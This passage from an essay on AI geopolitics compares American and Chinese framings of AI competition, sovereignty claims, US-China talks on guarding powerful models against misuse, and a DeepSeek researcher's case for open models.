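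Some readers thought Amodei's language made cooperation with China harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser considered it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the writer admits that the study did not test political leaders. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, supports export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. However, China's objections in 2023 were to the controls themselves, which would hurt it just as much if Amodei used politer words.

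The Chinese position mirrors the American one in some respects. In its 2017 plan, China's government called AI a new focus of international competition. Chhabra quotes Xi telling the Party's leaders in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Like the American authors, Chinese officials speak about humanity to the world and about national strength at home. Their principles also suit a country that is behind, which benefits from open access to technology, while the leading country benefits from restricting it.

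In other respects, Chinese officials describe a different danger. They object to being excluded and to one country dominating the technology, but they do not usually claim that an American lead would end human freedom. They want international rules rather than victory. But China's official national security doctrine puts "political security" first, which above all means keeping the Communist Party in power. When the government defends each country's right to choose its own system, it is also defending its own freedom to use AI against its critics. The initiative says that AI must remain under human control, but it gives Chinese citizens no say over the people who control it.

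The Trump administration also objects to global rules. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, its delegation presented "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). One of the delegates, Jacob Helberg, had sat on the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project-style programme. China appeals to sovereignty to protect its political system, while the United States does so to sell American AI to other countries.

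Despite this language, the two governments have looked for common ground. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that in May 2026 they discussed how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing the most powerful models. Bessent said that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. If he was right, a lead can encourage negotiation, as Amodei hopes. But by 2 October, soon after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

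The closest Chinese parallel to the essays is a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, which spread widely in China (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expected AI to match his own work within a year, and feared a future in which a few technology companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only weak versions. He kept working because he thought other companies would build it anyway if he stopped, which is much the same reason Amodei has given for founding Anthropic. But Liu worried that Anthropic might control the most advanced AI forever, and his remedy was to make the best models cheap and open to everyone.
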